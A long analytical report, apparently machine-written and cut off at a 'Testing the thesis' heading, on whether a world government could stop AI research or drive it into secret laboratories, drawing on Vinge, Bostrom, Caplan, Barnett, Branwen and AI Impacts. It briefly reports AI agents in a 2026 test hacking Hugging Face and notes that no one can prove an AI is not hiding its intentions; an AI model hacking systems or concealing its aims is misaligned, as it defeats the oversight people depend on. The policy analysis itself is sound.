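# Would a World Government Stop AI Research or Drive It Underground?

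## The scenario, the objection and their origins

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the attempt to build machines that can do what otherwise takes human thought. Some people who follow the field expect it to lead to superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than any person at nearly every intellectual task, and some of them want to prevent that. A world government might prevent it by forbidding further progress.

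In this report, a world government is an authority that can enforce its rules everywhere and has no rival state. It could be formal, with a constitution and a parliament, or it could exist only de facto, if one state or alliance grew so strong that every other government obeyed it while keeping its own flag and UN seat. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a broader term, singleton, for any world order with one decision-making agency at the top. A singleton might be a democracy, a dictatorship, a dominant AI, or a body of global norms with effective means of enforcement.

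No world government has ever existed, but imagining one removes the usual reason for thinking that nobody can stop AI. Today, a country that gives up AI research risks being overtaken by another that continues. A world government would have no rival countries. It would command every police force and customs post, it could license or close every chip factory, and researchers who fled would have nowhere to go. It could also take its time, because if a secret laboratory needed fifteen years to produce anything, the police would have fifteen years to find it.

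Critics answer that AI research is too easy to hide. A nuclear weapons programme needs rare material and heavy industrial equipment, whereas a programmer needs computers, which are everywhere. An inspector who reads the code may be unable to tell forbidden work from permitted work, partly because nobody knows exactly what a dangerous AI looks like until somebody has built one. The rewards for success would be huge, so people willing to take the risk would find funding. On this view, a ban would create black markets, and individuals, firms or officials would continue the research in secret laboratories. Officials deserve more attention than they usually get, because people inside the ruling authority would have the best equipment and cover, and perhaps the strongest motive.

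### Halting, slowing and displacing

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three possible outcomes of a ban. A ban might halt research, slow it, or displace it, meaning that research continues in secret at much the same rate.

Suppose a world government bans AI research, and of every hundred laboratories, ninety-nine close and one continues in secret. The ban would then have stopped nearly all research and driven the rest underground, so people who predicted either result would be right. Finding a secret laboratory shows that research has not stopped completely. It is much harder to find out whether the ban slowed research or only displaced it, because that requires comparing how much the hidden laboratories get done with how much the open ones they replaced did.

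Whether a ban succeeds also depends on its purpose. People who think superintelligence must never exist need a halt, or a slowdown so severe that it amounts to one, while those who want time to learn how to control it could be content with a thirty-year delay. Displacement suits neither group and is arguably worse than no ban, since the same machines would arrive at about the same time and no outsider would have examined them.

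### A treaty is not a government

Most real proposals for a ban involve a treaty among states that would remain sovereign. They could refuse to join, keep inspectors out, withdraw, or cheat using a whole country's resources. *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) gives examples from arms control. Neither the United States nor Russia would accept anytime, anywhere inspections under their strategic arms treaties of the early 1990s. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 with no means of investigation, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme despite having signed it.

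Crime and corruption would remain under a world government, but there would be no rival states to cheat. The failure of a treaty is therefore weak evidence that a world government would fail in the same way, though it does show how long a well-funded programme can stay hidden when inspectors have no right of entry.

### What a ban would have to control

A modern AI system consists largely of a very long list of numbers. In a process called training, computers adjust these numbers little by little as they work through data such as text or images. Training produces better results with more computing power, or compute, which comes from specialised chips. It also produces better results with more or better data, and with better algorithms, the methods computers use to adjust the numbers. Better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute.

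A government can control some of these ingredients more easily than others. Advanced chips are physical objects made in a small number of factories, but an algorithm can fit in a short paper or somebody's head, and data is easy to copy. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, would start with the hardware. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) calls for hard limits on the computation that anyone may use to train and run neural networks, the type of program behind today's systems.

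Some simple arithmetic shows why a limit of this kind, on its own, would tend to slow research and not halt it. Assume that capability depends on the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency, where efficiency measures how much each operation achieves compared with present methods. Let a government hold compute to 1/*k* of what a dangerous system would need today, and let efficiency double every *d* years. The limit then buys

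delay = *d* × log₂ *k* years.

If *k* is 1,000, efficiency has to double about ten times before somebody can build the dangerous system within the limit. If efficiency doubles every year, the ban delays the system by ten years. If the ban also scatters researchers and deprives them of the large computers they use to test ideas, so that each doubling takes five years, the delay is fifty years. An underground group that hides enough chips to have eight times the permitted compute needs three fewer doublings. These figures are only illustrative, and real capability may not be a simple product of compute and efficiency. But a true halt would also require efficiency to stop improving, and the authorities would have to police ideas to achieve that.

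### The argument from rivalry

The best-known early statement that nobody can prevent superintelligence comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, who spoke at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that machines of greater than human intelligence would appear, probably between 2005 and 2030, and that progress would then escape human control. He called this event the singularity. He wrote that if the singularity can happen at all, it will, even if every government understands the threat and fears it.

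Vinge's reason was competition. Advances in automation bring such an advantage, "economic, military, even artistic", that a law against them merely ensures that "someone else will get them first". This is a good argument about a world of many states but a weaker one about a world government, which Vinge does not discuss in the passage. Without rival states, most of the military advantage would disappear. Firms and artists would still want to outdo their competitors, so they would still be tempted to break the law, but that does not mean they could run a working laboratory.

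The scenario first appears in full in novels, and Vinge had already imagined a world without rivals in one of them. In *The Peace War* (1984), a group with an invincible new weapon, a force field that can seal off whole armies, topples the world's governments and suppresses technologies that could threaten its rule. Dissident "Tinkers" keep working on small electronics, surpass their rulers in that area and eventually defeat them. In Ken MacLeod's *The Star Fraction* (1995), a combined US/UN power leaves daily government to many tiny states but enforces a few laws on all of them, including a ban on AI and certain other research. The exact list of forbidden subjects is secret, and the US/UN kills everyone directly involved in a violation. An intelligent machine still emerges from financial software that nobody had meant to make intelligent. Novels don't prove what would happen, but these two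 suggest ways a ban could fail. Researchers could use equipment too small for the authorities to bother with, or permitted software could turn into the forbidden kind.

### From knowledge to chips

The policy debate started from an essay that Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published in *Wired* in 2000. Joy urged humanity to give up the most dangerous lines of research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, a policy he called relinquishment. Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, agreed with Joy about the danger but rejected relinquishment. He wrote that bans "cannot and will not be implemented". He argued that states will not give up technologies that promise cures and cleaner industry, and that they also need research to defend themselves against anyone who cheats. He wanted supranational agencies to regulate the technologies, with the power to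 conduct surveillance, verify compliance and impose penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force.

Most of these reasons concern politics among states, which a world government determined to ban AI would by assumption have overcome. Two of his points would still apply under such a government. He argued that monitoring systems can always be deceived, and that laboratories have become so small that even surprise inspections lose their value. For AI he went further and called the idea of a "facility" irrelevant, so that surveillance would have to cover the world's entire information infrastructure. That view was reasonable in 2007. It fits less well with systems whose training fills large data centres, although it may still describe early, exploratory work.

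A year later, Anthony Berglas accepted the objection for software but rejected it for hardware. Berglas (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, compares a ban on writing intelligent programs to an attempt to stop the spread of knowledge, because once the field is close to success, a small team of clever programmers anywhere could finish the job. Making chips, however, takes very pure silicon, extremely precise machinery and large teams with many specialities, and nobody can do it in a garage. He therefore proposed outlawing the production of faster computers to deprive any AI of processing power. He modelled the proposal on nuclear fuel. A bomb is fairly easy to make once one has the plutonium or enriched uranium, and the world has relied on the difficulty of getting them.

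Berglas himself saw that the computers already in use might be powerful enough. Desktop machines then recognised speech nearly as well as people, and he estimated that this task takes up well over 0.01% of the brain's volume. He inferred that a machine ten thousand times as fast as a desktop should match a whole brain. He admits this is very rough, but if it is anywhere near right, a freeze on new chips would come too late. Ideally, he thought, governments would also destroy existing processors and go back to machines of about 10 megahertz and one megabyte of memory, roughly a desktop of 1990 and a thousand times weaker than the computers of his day. He expected even this to delay disaster by only "a few decades or centuries". In the terms used above, he was proposing to slow AI, and he said little about who would enforce it.

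The question of enforcement came up when people worried about AI argued online over "global technological stasis", a deliberate end to progress in computing or in technology generally. One defender of the idea conceded that a ban on AI research would probably fail once computers were powerful enough, but thought governments might still stop progress in computing before then. A sceptic agreed that limiting hardware should delay AI, since programmers with less hardware need cleverer methods, but replied that stasis looked at least as hard to achieve as a ban on AI alone. An AI project may need a great deal of money before it yields anything, whereas slightly faster computers pay for themselves at once, and any country that held back would soon fall behind. Stasis therefore seemed to need a world government, and the sceptic doubted that one would arise within a century unless somebody first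 gained a decisive advantage from AI. That ruler could forbid AI to everybody else, but the research would already have succeeded. One participant answered that a large alliance such as NATO might be able to enforce stasis without ruling the world.

The fullest case for using chip factories as the point of control is *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen. *Slowing Moore's Law* argues that a "singleton world government" or similar body could slow the long, steady improvement of computer chips known as Moore's law. When Branwen wrote, fewer than fourteen companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing. Twenty companies could make chips of an older generation (130 nanometres), but only five could make the newest (22 or 20 nanometres). A factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC was planning one at more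 than $26 billion, about as much as the Manhattan Project cost in 2012 dollars. Branwen argues that such plants are beyond the reach of small terrorist groups but well within the reach of states.

Branwen thinks the economies of scale in chipmaking are too steep for production to split up into small hidden workshops. Manufacturers learn by making chips in enormous quantities, so small workshops would make worse chips at higher prices, which is what the regulator wanted. He replies to the objection that Moore's law had already survived for sixty years by saying that governments had subsidised it and nobody had tried to stop it. Its long success is therefore weak evidence of how chipmaking would fare under a hostile regime.

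This is a strong reply to the claim that computing is impossible to control, but it doesn't answer the whole objection. Branwen was chiefly concerned with brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a human brain, which needs vast computing power. He acknowledged that AI built from scratch might need much less if someone found efficient algorithms, and that slower hardware would make this kind of AI more likely to come first. A government that controlled the factories would also have to deal with all the chips they had already shipped.

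More recent critics focus on the spread of ideas. *Restricting dangerous research*, an essay that compares AI in 2025 with cryptography in the twentieth century, points out that AI researchers tend to publish openly and that one social media post can reach millions of people within hours. Its author considers it infeasible to inspect all this work in advance "unless highly stringent laws were passed". That is a large exception, since the scenario assumes a government that could pass such laws. But even that government could do little about papers that people had already read.

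### Where politics stands in late 2026

The wish to stop superintelligence has spread well beyond online forums. In September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act at once and not wait for another "warning shot". The researcher Aaron Scher and colleagues have gone further and drafted an international agreement.

Aguirre's (2026) article in *Statement* appeared during the opening week of the UN General Assembly, which AI dominated, and responded to events there. On Monday, September 21, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", after AI agents in an OpenAI test had hacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer. The same day, a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that humans must keep control of AI. On Tuesday, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for "responsible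 pacing" of the technology, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On Wednesday, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

With the United States opposed, even a treaty would lack the home country of several leading AI companies, and a world government is further off still. Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" offers a reason to want global control that strong, while the economist Bryan Caplan fears that a world government would mean permanent totalitarianism. Aguirre instead asked every country to pass and enforce laws within its own borders. These would license AI companies, hold them and their executives liable for harm, bar those that fail basic safety requirements from its market, and halt the most dangerous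 work, above all on AI that improves itself.

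## Arguments from political theory

A world government would end AI research only if it were both willing and able to. No such government has ever existed, and most writers on the subject focused on totalitarianism or engineered plagues and treated AI as a side issue, but many of their arguments also apply to AI.

### Would a world government want a ban?

Vinge thought nobody could stop AI because states and firms compete. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, worries about what would happen if that competition ended. He asks why the main examples of totalitarianism, in which the state tries to control every part of life, were so short-lived. Hitler's Reich lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let its people return to fairly normal lives after Mao.

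In extracts from a draft chapter posted on the economics site Econlib (2005), Caplan argues that totalitarian states struggle with succession. To last, such a state has to raise new leaders who still believe in it. But while freer countries exist, it also has to expose these future leaders to the outside world or fall "dangerously behind" its rivals, and what the leaders learn there demoralises them. A state without rivals avoids this problem because it can shut out new ideas and let its technology stand still without being overtaken.

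Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) notes that when a state stagnates today, other states tend to overtake or invade it, some of its people emigrate, foreign technology filters in, and the sight of richer neighbours encourages reformers. None of this would happen to a bad singleton. One of the main complaints in the libertarian Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* is that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". Having nowhere else to go would also make a ban on research easier to enforce.

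In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. This estimate excludes world governments that are benign or short-lived, and it does not directly concern AI. Caplan admitted that it involved guesswork, and he added on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the scenario. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, puts the risk much lower in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, arguing that most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would not be truly perpetual.

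Caplan's argument shows that a world government could do without AI, but not that it would choose to. A ruler who no longer needs new technology to survive may still want it for comfort, prestige or a longer life.

A world government's aims would probably depend on how it came to exist. Caplan warns that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the rationale for creating one, and a government founded to save humanity from AI would have a motive to restrict it from the start. The forum post *Singleton* is more hopeful, suggesting that workable rules for AI become "at least conceivable" under a single government. By contrast, a government that had conquered the world with the help of AI would know how useful the technology was.

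The motive would also have to last. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett (2023) gives some reasons to expect a ban to outlive its original purpose. If developers have to prove a new system safe before the ban ends, they may fail for decades or even centuries, since nobody knows how to prove that an AI is not hiding its intentions. Computing power would also build up during the ban, and officials would hesitate to lift it because doing so could cause a sudden jump in what AI can do. Barnett's precedent is Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, which the government meant to last three months but which became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country.

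In his personal judgement, there is a 10% to 50% chance that society will adopt legal restrictions that hold back advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. But he also points out that AI might make people far richer and speed up cures for disease. Each generation under the restrictions would have to turn down these benefits, and the policy would end if just one refused.

### The ruler's own laboratory

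Suppose the ruler does want a ban. The obvious temptation is to forbid research to everybody else and carry on in private.

Bostrom wrote in his essay on singletons that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use its superiority to stop others from catching up, especially in the areas that matter for its own security. Banning AI research for everyone but itself would be an easy way for a world government to do that.

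Governments and the theorists who imagine them tend to regard such exemptions for the state as natural. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom supposes that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. He imagines the United States trying to ban all nuclear physics "outside high-security government facilities". Later he suggests that a world body that had abolished nuclear weapons might keep an arsenal in case anybody tried to rebuild one. The AI equivalent is a world government that goes on developing the most capable systems because somebody might be building one in secret.

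The ruler would have other reasons to want AI. Police who have to watch billions of people need machines to do most of the watching. Caplan considers any technology that "helps solve the problem of succession" to be the main technical danger, because succession brings these regimes down. A machine that kept enforcing the founder's wishes after the founder's death would largely solve this problem.

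Some rivalry would remain under a world government, even without rival states. The government would still have an army, a security service and several people who expect to lead it next. Any of them might want a capable AI before the others get one, and they would have access to the confiscated computers.

Still, a ruler has reason to fear the technology. A system much cleverer than its owner might not stay under control, and laboratory staff might leak the secret, as careless or disgruntled employees eventually do in Bostrom's story. A prudent dictator might decide that having no laboratory is safer than having a loyal one. An official monopoly might also work more slowly than today's companies do, because it would have no competitors. But that would not satisfy anyone who thinks superintelligence must never exist, because the government would still be building it.

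### Can a technology stay uninvented?

The most general reason to doubt that any ban could last is the technological completion conjecture in *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009). The conjecture is that humanity will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops.

The reasoning is that researchers can reach the same capability by many routes. If a government bans one line of work and lets the rest of science continue, somebody may reach the forbidden capability indirectly. Or better instruments and better understanding may make the direct route so easy that "even a tiny effort will succeed". If a government banned AI but allowed brain science, statistics and faster chips for other purposes, a secret AI project would become a little easier every year.

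Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be too difficult to reach with any amount of effort, or people might never develop some technology that they could have developed, even though research in general continues. A ban on AI that worked forever would be an example of the second, so anyone who cites the conjecture to prove such a ban impossible is assuming what they want to prove. The conjecture also has no deadline, so even if it is true, a ban might hold for ten thousand years, which most supporters would call a success.

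In the same essay, Bostrom finds it relatively unlikely that humanity would decide to stop developing technology beyond a certain level. He asks what would make enough people unwilling to continue, how the decision could take effect everywhere and leave "no country and no underground movement" able to carry on, and how the policy would survive for tens of thousands of years. He adds that the means of enforcement, such as intensive global surveillance, might change human life as deeply as the technology itself.

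Under a world government, by definition, no independent country could continue AI research, so the remaining obstacle to stopping it is an underground movement. Bostrom was also asking about giving up technology in general, and AI alone is much less to give up.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Ten years later, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asked what it would take to stop people who are determined and hard to detect. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least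 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

In the semi-anarchic condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so would greatly harm them too.

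Bostrom has little faith in secrecy, and he illustrates why with a story about a bomb made from glass and a battery. After the government closes the physics departments, the dismissed physicists wonder what the danger is, and some of them work it out. A few tell colleagues to impress them, and perhaps somebody publishes the secret in protest. Scientists abroad discover it independently. Bostrom is equally doubtful about confiscation when the ingredients are common. Police could seize batteries and ban glassmaking, but old glass would remain for a long time.

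Bostrom thinks it sensible to give up particular lines of work, such as research into enriching uranium with lasers, but he calls a general end to technological development "exceedingly unpromising". He would also slow dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. However, he finds only two measures strong enough to protect against the full range of possible black balls, and they deal with different threats.

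If a technology is dangerous in the hands of a few states or other powerful organisations, the remedy is effective global governance. Bostrom writes that the solution then "becomes trivial", because the world authority can forbid the dangerous use and inspect as much as it needs to. If individuals or small groups can use the technology to kill millions, the remedy is preventive policing that stops practically everyone in time.

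Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. It uploads sound and pictures continuously, and AI programs classify the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. When something looks suspicious, an officer at a "patriot monitoring station" watches the feed and can speak to the wearer or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. If the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost roughly a trillion dollars a year, less than 1% of world output. Encryption, which Bostrom had listed in 2005 as an obstacle to some kinds of singleton, would be little help to a suspect, because the cameras would see the screen and the keyboard.

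Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and he writes that the paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of arguments for and against surveillance and global governance, though readers often take it for a proposal. He claims only that the possibility of a black ball is one reason in their favour, and a stronger one the more probable the hypothesis is. He also warns that despots could use the surveillance system to protect themselves from revolt, and that if a pernicious ideology captured a world government, the result might be irreversible. He calls a surveillance system that governments build and hold in reserve "turnkey totalitarianism".

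The paper discusses AI only briefly, and AI could fit either of Bostrom's cases, depending on how much computing a dangerous system needs. If it needs a vast data centre, only states and giant firms can build one, and a world government needs little more than the power it has by definition to stop them. If a few computers in a spare room are enough, little short of the freedom tag would enforce a ban. The same ban could start out easy to enforce and become impossible to enforce as computing gets cheaper.

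### Barnett's argument from falling costs

Barnett argues that this would happen. He was trying to persuade effective altruists not to campaign for an indefinite pause in AI development, but his reasoning works equally well as a forecast.

Barnett argues from the example of tax havens that a long pause on AI would probably need a world government. Governments share an interest in taxing capital, but a country that offers a low rate attracts money from all the others, so tax havens survive every attempt to abolish them. A country that defied a ban on AI could gain far more than a tax haven does.

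Barnett then argues that even a world government would struggle. From an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs, he infers that it should eventually be possible to train an AI of human ability with about 10²⁴ FLOP, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about thirty years to do that many, and in 2023 this amount of computation cost about $1 million. Nobody then knew how to make a machine learn as efficiently as a brain does, but a brain weighs 1.4 kilograms and runs on 12 watts, so Barnett sees no law of nature against cheap human-level intelligence. Once someone has trained such a system, others can copy it, perhaps onto ordinary consumer devices.

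Barnett says the price of computation has halved about every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban made hardware 1,000% more expensive, or 11 times its former price, it would take about 3.5 halvings (log₂ 11) to bring the price back down. That would be about 7 years at two years per halving, or a little over 10 at three. Barnett writes that it "may only take a decade".

Better algorithms would shorten the wait. Barnett cites an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that the computation needed for a given level of performance in computer vision halved about every nine months, though with wide uncertainty. Since this progress comes largely from small experiments and ideas that researchers share online, Barnett thinks that halting it would take an unprecedented system of global monitoring and a police force that suppresses what people ordinarily consider free speech. He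 concludes that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require "a global police state". He quotes the passage about the freedom tag to show what that could mean, and admits that he is uncertain.

The weak point in the hardware calculation is Barnett's undefended premise that chips keep getting cheaper during the ban. Chips get cheaper because manufacturers sell them in huge numbers and spend the proceeds on developing the next generation. If a ban made chips 11 times as expensive, sales would collapse, and manufacturers would lose much of the money they use to improve them. Berglas and Branwen wanted to control the factories for this reason. If prices took ten years to halve, the effect of the ban would last about 35 years, and if prices stopped falling, it would be permanent.

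The premise is sounder if the government bans only AI. People would still buy faster chips for games, phones and weather forecasts, and some of those chips could also run AI. A government that allowed this would have to tighten its controls every year just to keep the real cost of illegal computing steady. The price of illegal hardware relative to legal hardware would have to rise by 26% to 41% a year. After thirty years, illegal hardware would have to cost between 1,000 and 33,000 times as much as legal hardware.

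So the calculation about hardware might not apply to a world government willing to hold back computing in general. It would still have to deal with algorithms, which matter more. The table shows how long an elevenfold price rise would delay a project under different assumptions, if capability depends only on the product of hardware and algorithmic efficiency.

| What happens under the ban | Years until the effect is gone |
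|---|---|
| Chip prices halve every 2 years, algorithms stand still | 7 |
| Chip prices halve every 3 years, algorithms stand still | 10 |
| Chip prices halve every 2.5 years, computation needed halves every 9 months | 2 |
| Chip prices stop falling, computation needed halves every 9 months | 2.6 |
| Chip prices stop falling, computation needed halves every 5 years | 17 |
| Neither improves | No limit |

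If algorithms keep improving at the old rate, a complete stop in hardware progress adds only about seven months. Most of the delay depends on whether the ban slows the flow of ideas. Barnett's figure of nine months comes from a field in which thousands of people worked openly with good equipment, and he gives no estimate for a few people working in hiding. His elevenfold price rise is also an example, not an upper limit, since a government that owned every chip factory might keep illegal buyers from getting large quantities at any price.

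### When a secret project is worth the risk

For a ban to hold, Barnett notes, it has to be stronger than the incentive to break it. In its simplest form, a secret project goes ahead if

*G* > *C* + *p* × *F*,

where *G* is the gain its backers expect, *C* is the cost, *p* is the chance of detection and *F* is the penalty, all in the same units.

Suppose a hypothetical project costs $50 million and has an expected gain of $1 billion, and its backers dread the punishment as much as a loss of $2 billion. They go ahead unless the chance of detection is above about 48%. If the government triples the cost, the threshold only falls to about 43%, because the cost is still small compared with the expected gain. But the expected gain also depends on the chance that the project works. If a shortage of chips makes success ten times less likely, the expected gain drops to $100 million, and a 2.5% chance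 of detection is enough to deter the backers. Restricting computing power therefore deters them much more by making failure likely than by making the attempt expensive.

A world government would change the cost of secret AI research, the chance of detection, the penalties and the gain. Costs would rise because nobody could buy advanced chips openly or put a laboratory in a friendly country. Detection would become more likely because inspectors could go anywhere and keep looking for years. If they had a 10% chance of finding a project each year, they would have a 79% chance of finding a fifteen-year project before it finished. Penalties would be harder to escape without foreign asylum. The effect on the gain is less clear. No enemy state would pay for a weapon, and nobody could sell an illegal AI on the open market, but the first group to succeed would have no competitors.

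Deterrence could still fail in at least three situations. First, the prize might be very large. A group that expected its AI to overthrow the government would also expect to escape punishment if it succeeded, so harsher penalties would do little to discourage it. Second, there might be many attempts. With the same 10% chance of detection each year, about twenty of every hundred fifteen-year projects would finish unnoticed, which might be acceptable if the goal were to delay AI but not if it were to stop it. Third, some people don't weigh the risk of punishment against the reward. Bostrom points out that deterrence is inadequate against the apocalyptic residual even if every one of them is certain to get caught. Well-meaning researchers who sincerely believed that AI would abolish death might be just as hard to deter.

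The authorities themselves would have the best prospects of running a secret AI project. Officials already have the hardware, so they would have to spend little. The inspectors work for them or for a colleague, so both the chance of detection and the likely penalty are small. The gain could include staying in power indefinitely. To enforce its ban on its own officials, a world government would need inspectors whom its leaders could not dismiss. It's hard to say who would protect those inspectors, since by definition no other state would be as powerful.

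### Ordinary regulation as an alternative

Stopping everybody from doing AI research would take the police state Barnett describes, but a ban that discouraged nearly everybody might need much less policing. The main statement of this view is *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023), an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI. The essay replies to Barnett by name, and its main example is nuclear power.

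In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but it has supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. Between 1978 and 2013, American utilities started no plants that they eventually finished, and the one they started in 2013 was not ready until 2023. Reactors remained legal, but according to AI Impacts, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept adding requirements until new plants no longer made economic sense. Countries that still build reactors use types developed before 1970. Restricting nuclear power this way did not require a police state, and the rest of the economy kept growing.

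AI Impacts explains the stagnation by how innovation works. Most new ideas in an industry come from one or a few cities, and such clusters need capital, educated people, the rule of law and the hope of profit. When regulation crushes a cluster, it usually doesn't reappear somewhere else, and countries that flout international rules seldom attract one. The group concludes that preventing an invention is much easier than stopping its spread. For AI, it expects algorithmic progress to "dramatically slow down" under a long pause, as money and talent leave for other industries. It also relies, as Branwen does, on there being few leading chip companies.

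The example seriously weakens the idea that rivalry forces every state to pursue every useful technology, because these states had rivals and still let nuclear power stagnate. It is weaker evidence about secret laboratories. There was never much reason to hide a nuclear power station, which is enormous, earns money only by selling electricity openly, and does a job that coal or gas can also do. A working AI, by contrast, could be worth a great deal to a sole owner, and people can copy it. AI Impacts concedes that AI research is easier to do remotely than most research and that its results travel easily as software. It also lists the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme as a problem for its own case.

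Barnett also uses the nuclear example, as one way an indefinite pause might come about. The two sides differ mostly about duration. AI Impacts says that most of its historical evidence concerns pauses of about fifty years, which helps in thinking about a century but much less about a thousand years. It doubts that a police state would do better than normal regulation over a period that long. An institution survives if each generation persuades the next that it is worth keeping, and people who stop believing in a police state will not maintain it.

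That makes norms part of the enforcement. If nearly everyone came to regard work on superintelligence with the disgust many people feel about human cloning, few would attempt it and many would report those who did. Bostrom is sceptical about relying on norms when one person can cause a disaster. Nobody knows in advance whether it would take one malicious user or ten thousand to cause a disaster with a new technology, so he estimates that halving the number of people who want to cause destruction might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. But he accepts that changing or screening people helps much more while a technology still takes rare skills and special equipment. Advanced AI research would be in that position as long as it needed large numbers of chips. A government could then watch the factories, the data centres and a fairly small profession, and leave everyone else alone.

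### Is surveillance the greater danger?

Other critics would object to the freedom tag even if it worked. Caplan advises people who want the world to unite against threats to humanity to consider that "unification itself is the greater threat". In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok argues against Bostrom in detail. He accepts for the sake of argument that there are black balls in the urn, but still thinks global surveillance would do more harm than good, even by the standards of someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe.

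Tabarrok's main reason is that a government with the power to prevent a disaster won't necessarily want to use that power well. Economists have known for centuries that farm subsidies are wasteful, yet almost every country pays them because they benefit a small, well-organised group. A state that could watch everybody could stay rich and powerful without stopping pandemics, and might even start them to keep its position. Tabarrok prefers to leave decisions about technology to many separate people, who compete and make different mistakes. He expects other inventions, such as vaccines and better masks, to provide protection.

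This last hope has a timing problem, because someone could use a dangerous invention before everyone else has the protection. Tabarrok also sometimes writes as if Bostrom had recommended the Panopticon. But his point about incentives is relevant to whether a ban would work, as well as whether it would be good. Rulers with total surveillance would use it first against threats to themselves, and they might not see a laboratory run by their friends as a threat. Tabarrok adds that the Panopticon would be an odd way to prevent dangerous advanced AI, because it would feed most of what humans see and hear to an AI system that can summon armed officers.

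### Where argument runs out

Barnett and AI Impacts could both be right about the first fifty years. Their forecasts for the next fifty depend on how fast algorithms improve once most researchers have left and the rest have lost their large computers. Barnett uses the rate from a period of unrestricted research, and AI Impacts expects a sharp fall, but neither has measured the rate under a ban. They would also need to know how much computation a dangerous system requires, because that determines whether inspectors have to watch a few hundred buildings or every home on Earth.

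Logic is even less useful for predicting what the ruler would do. A government without rivals could give up AI or keep it for itself at little risk, and it would have strong incentives for either choice. Past rulers have unified most of the world they knew, and some of them restricted a useful technology when no serious competitor could punish them for it. Their choices, and whether their successors kept to them, are better evidence than any deduction about what such a ruler ought to want.

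## Historical comparison of unified states that restricted a technology

David Hume wrote in 1742 that division into small states helps learning by stopping "the progress of authority as well as that of power". Immanuel Kant added in 1784 that no European state could let its civilisation slacken without losing influence to the rest. The economic historian Joel Mokyr draws on such ideas to explain why Europe industrialised first. Rulers and churches tend to resist new ideas, because a new idea implies that the people in charge have been wrong. But where there are many governments, a thinker in trouble with one can move to another. In *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development*, Mokyr (2005) treats this freedom to leave as the main reason no ruler could control Europe's intellectuals. This implies that a single ruler over the whole continent might have been able to control them.

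Mokyr's column for VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, gives Galileo as an example. Smugglers took his banned books out of Italy, and printers in Protestant cities published them, the *Dialogo* in Strasbourg in 1635 and the *Discorsi* in Leiden in 1638. If Strasbourg and Leiden had obeyed Rome, the smugglers would have had nowhere to take the books.

Mokyr also retells a Roman story about an inventor with nowhere to go. The man offers the emperor Tiberius unbreakable glass. Tiberius makes sure that nobody else knows the secret and then has him killed, to protect the profits of the imperial glassworks. The story may well be a legend, but it shows why secrecy matters, since killing an inventor suppresses an invention only if nobody else knows how to make it. Mokyr points out that knowledge is very hard to eradicate once it has spread, because it survives as long as one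 person has it, and people can also write it down.

The Stanford historian Walter Scheidel applies the same reasoning to whole civilisations in his book *Escape from Rome*. In a passage quoted by Marginal Revolution (2019), he calculates that East Asia had a single dominant power in 68% of the years between 220 BCE and 1875, while Europe had a balance of powers in 98% of the years he counts. Scheidel told Stanford News (2019) that Europe's divisions caused great suffering but that the competition fostered innovation. In his view, Rome made modern development possible "by going away and never coming back" (quoted from the book by the Schumacher Center for a New Economics).

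### Testing the thesis

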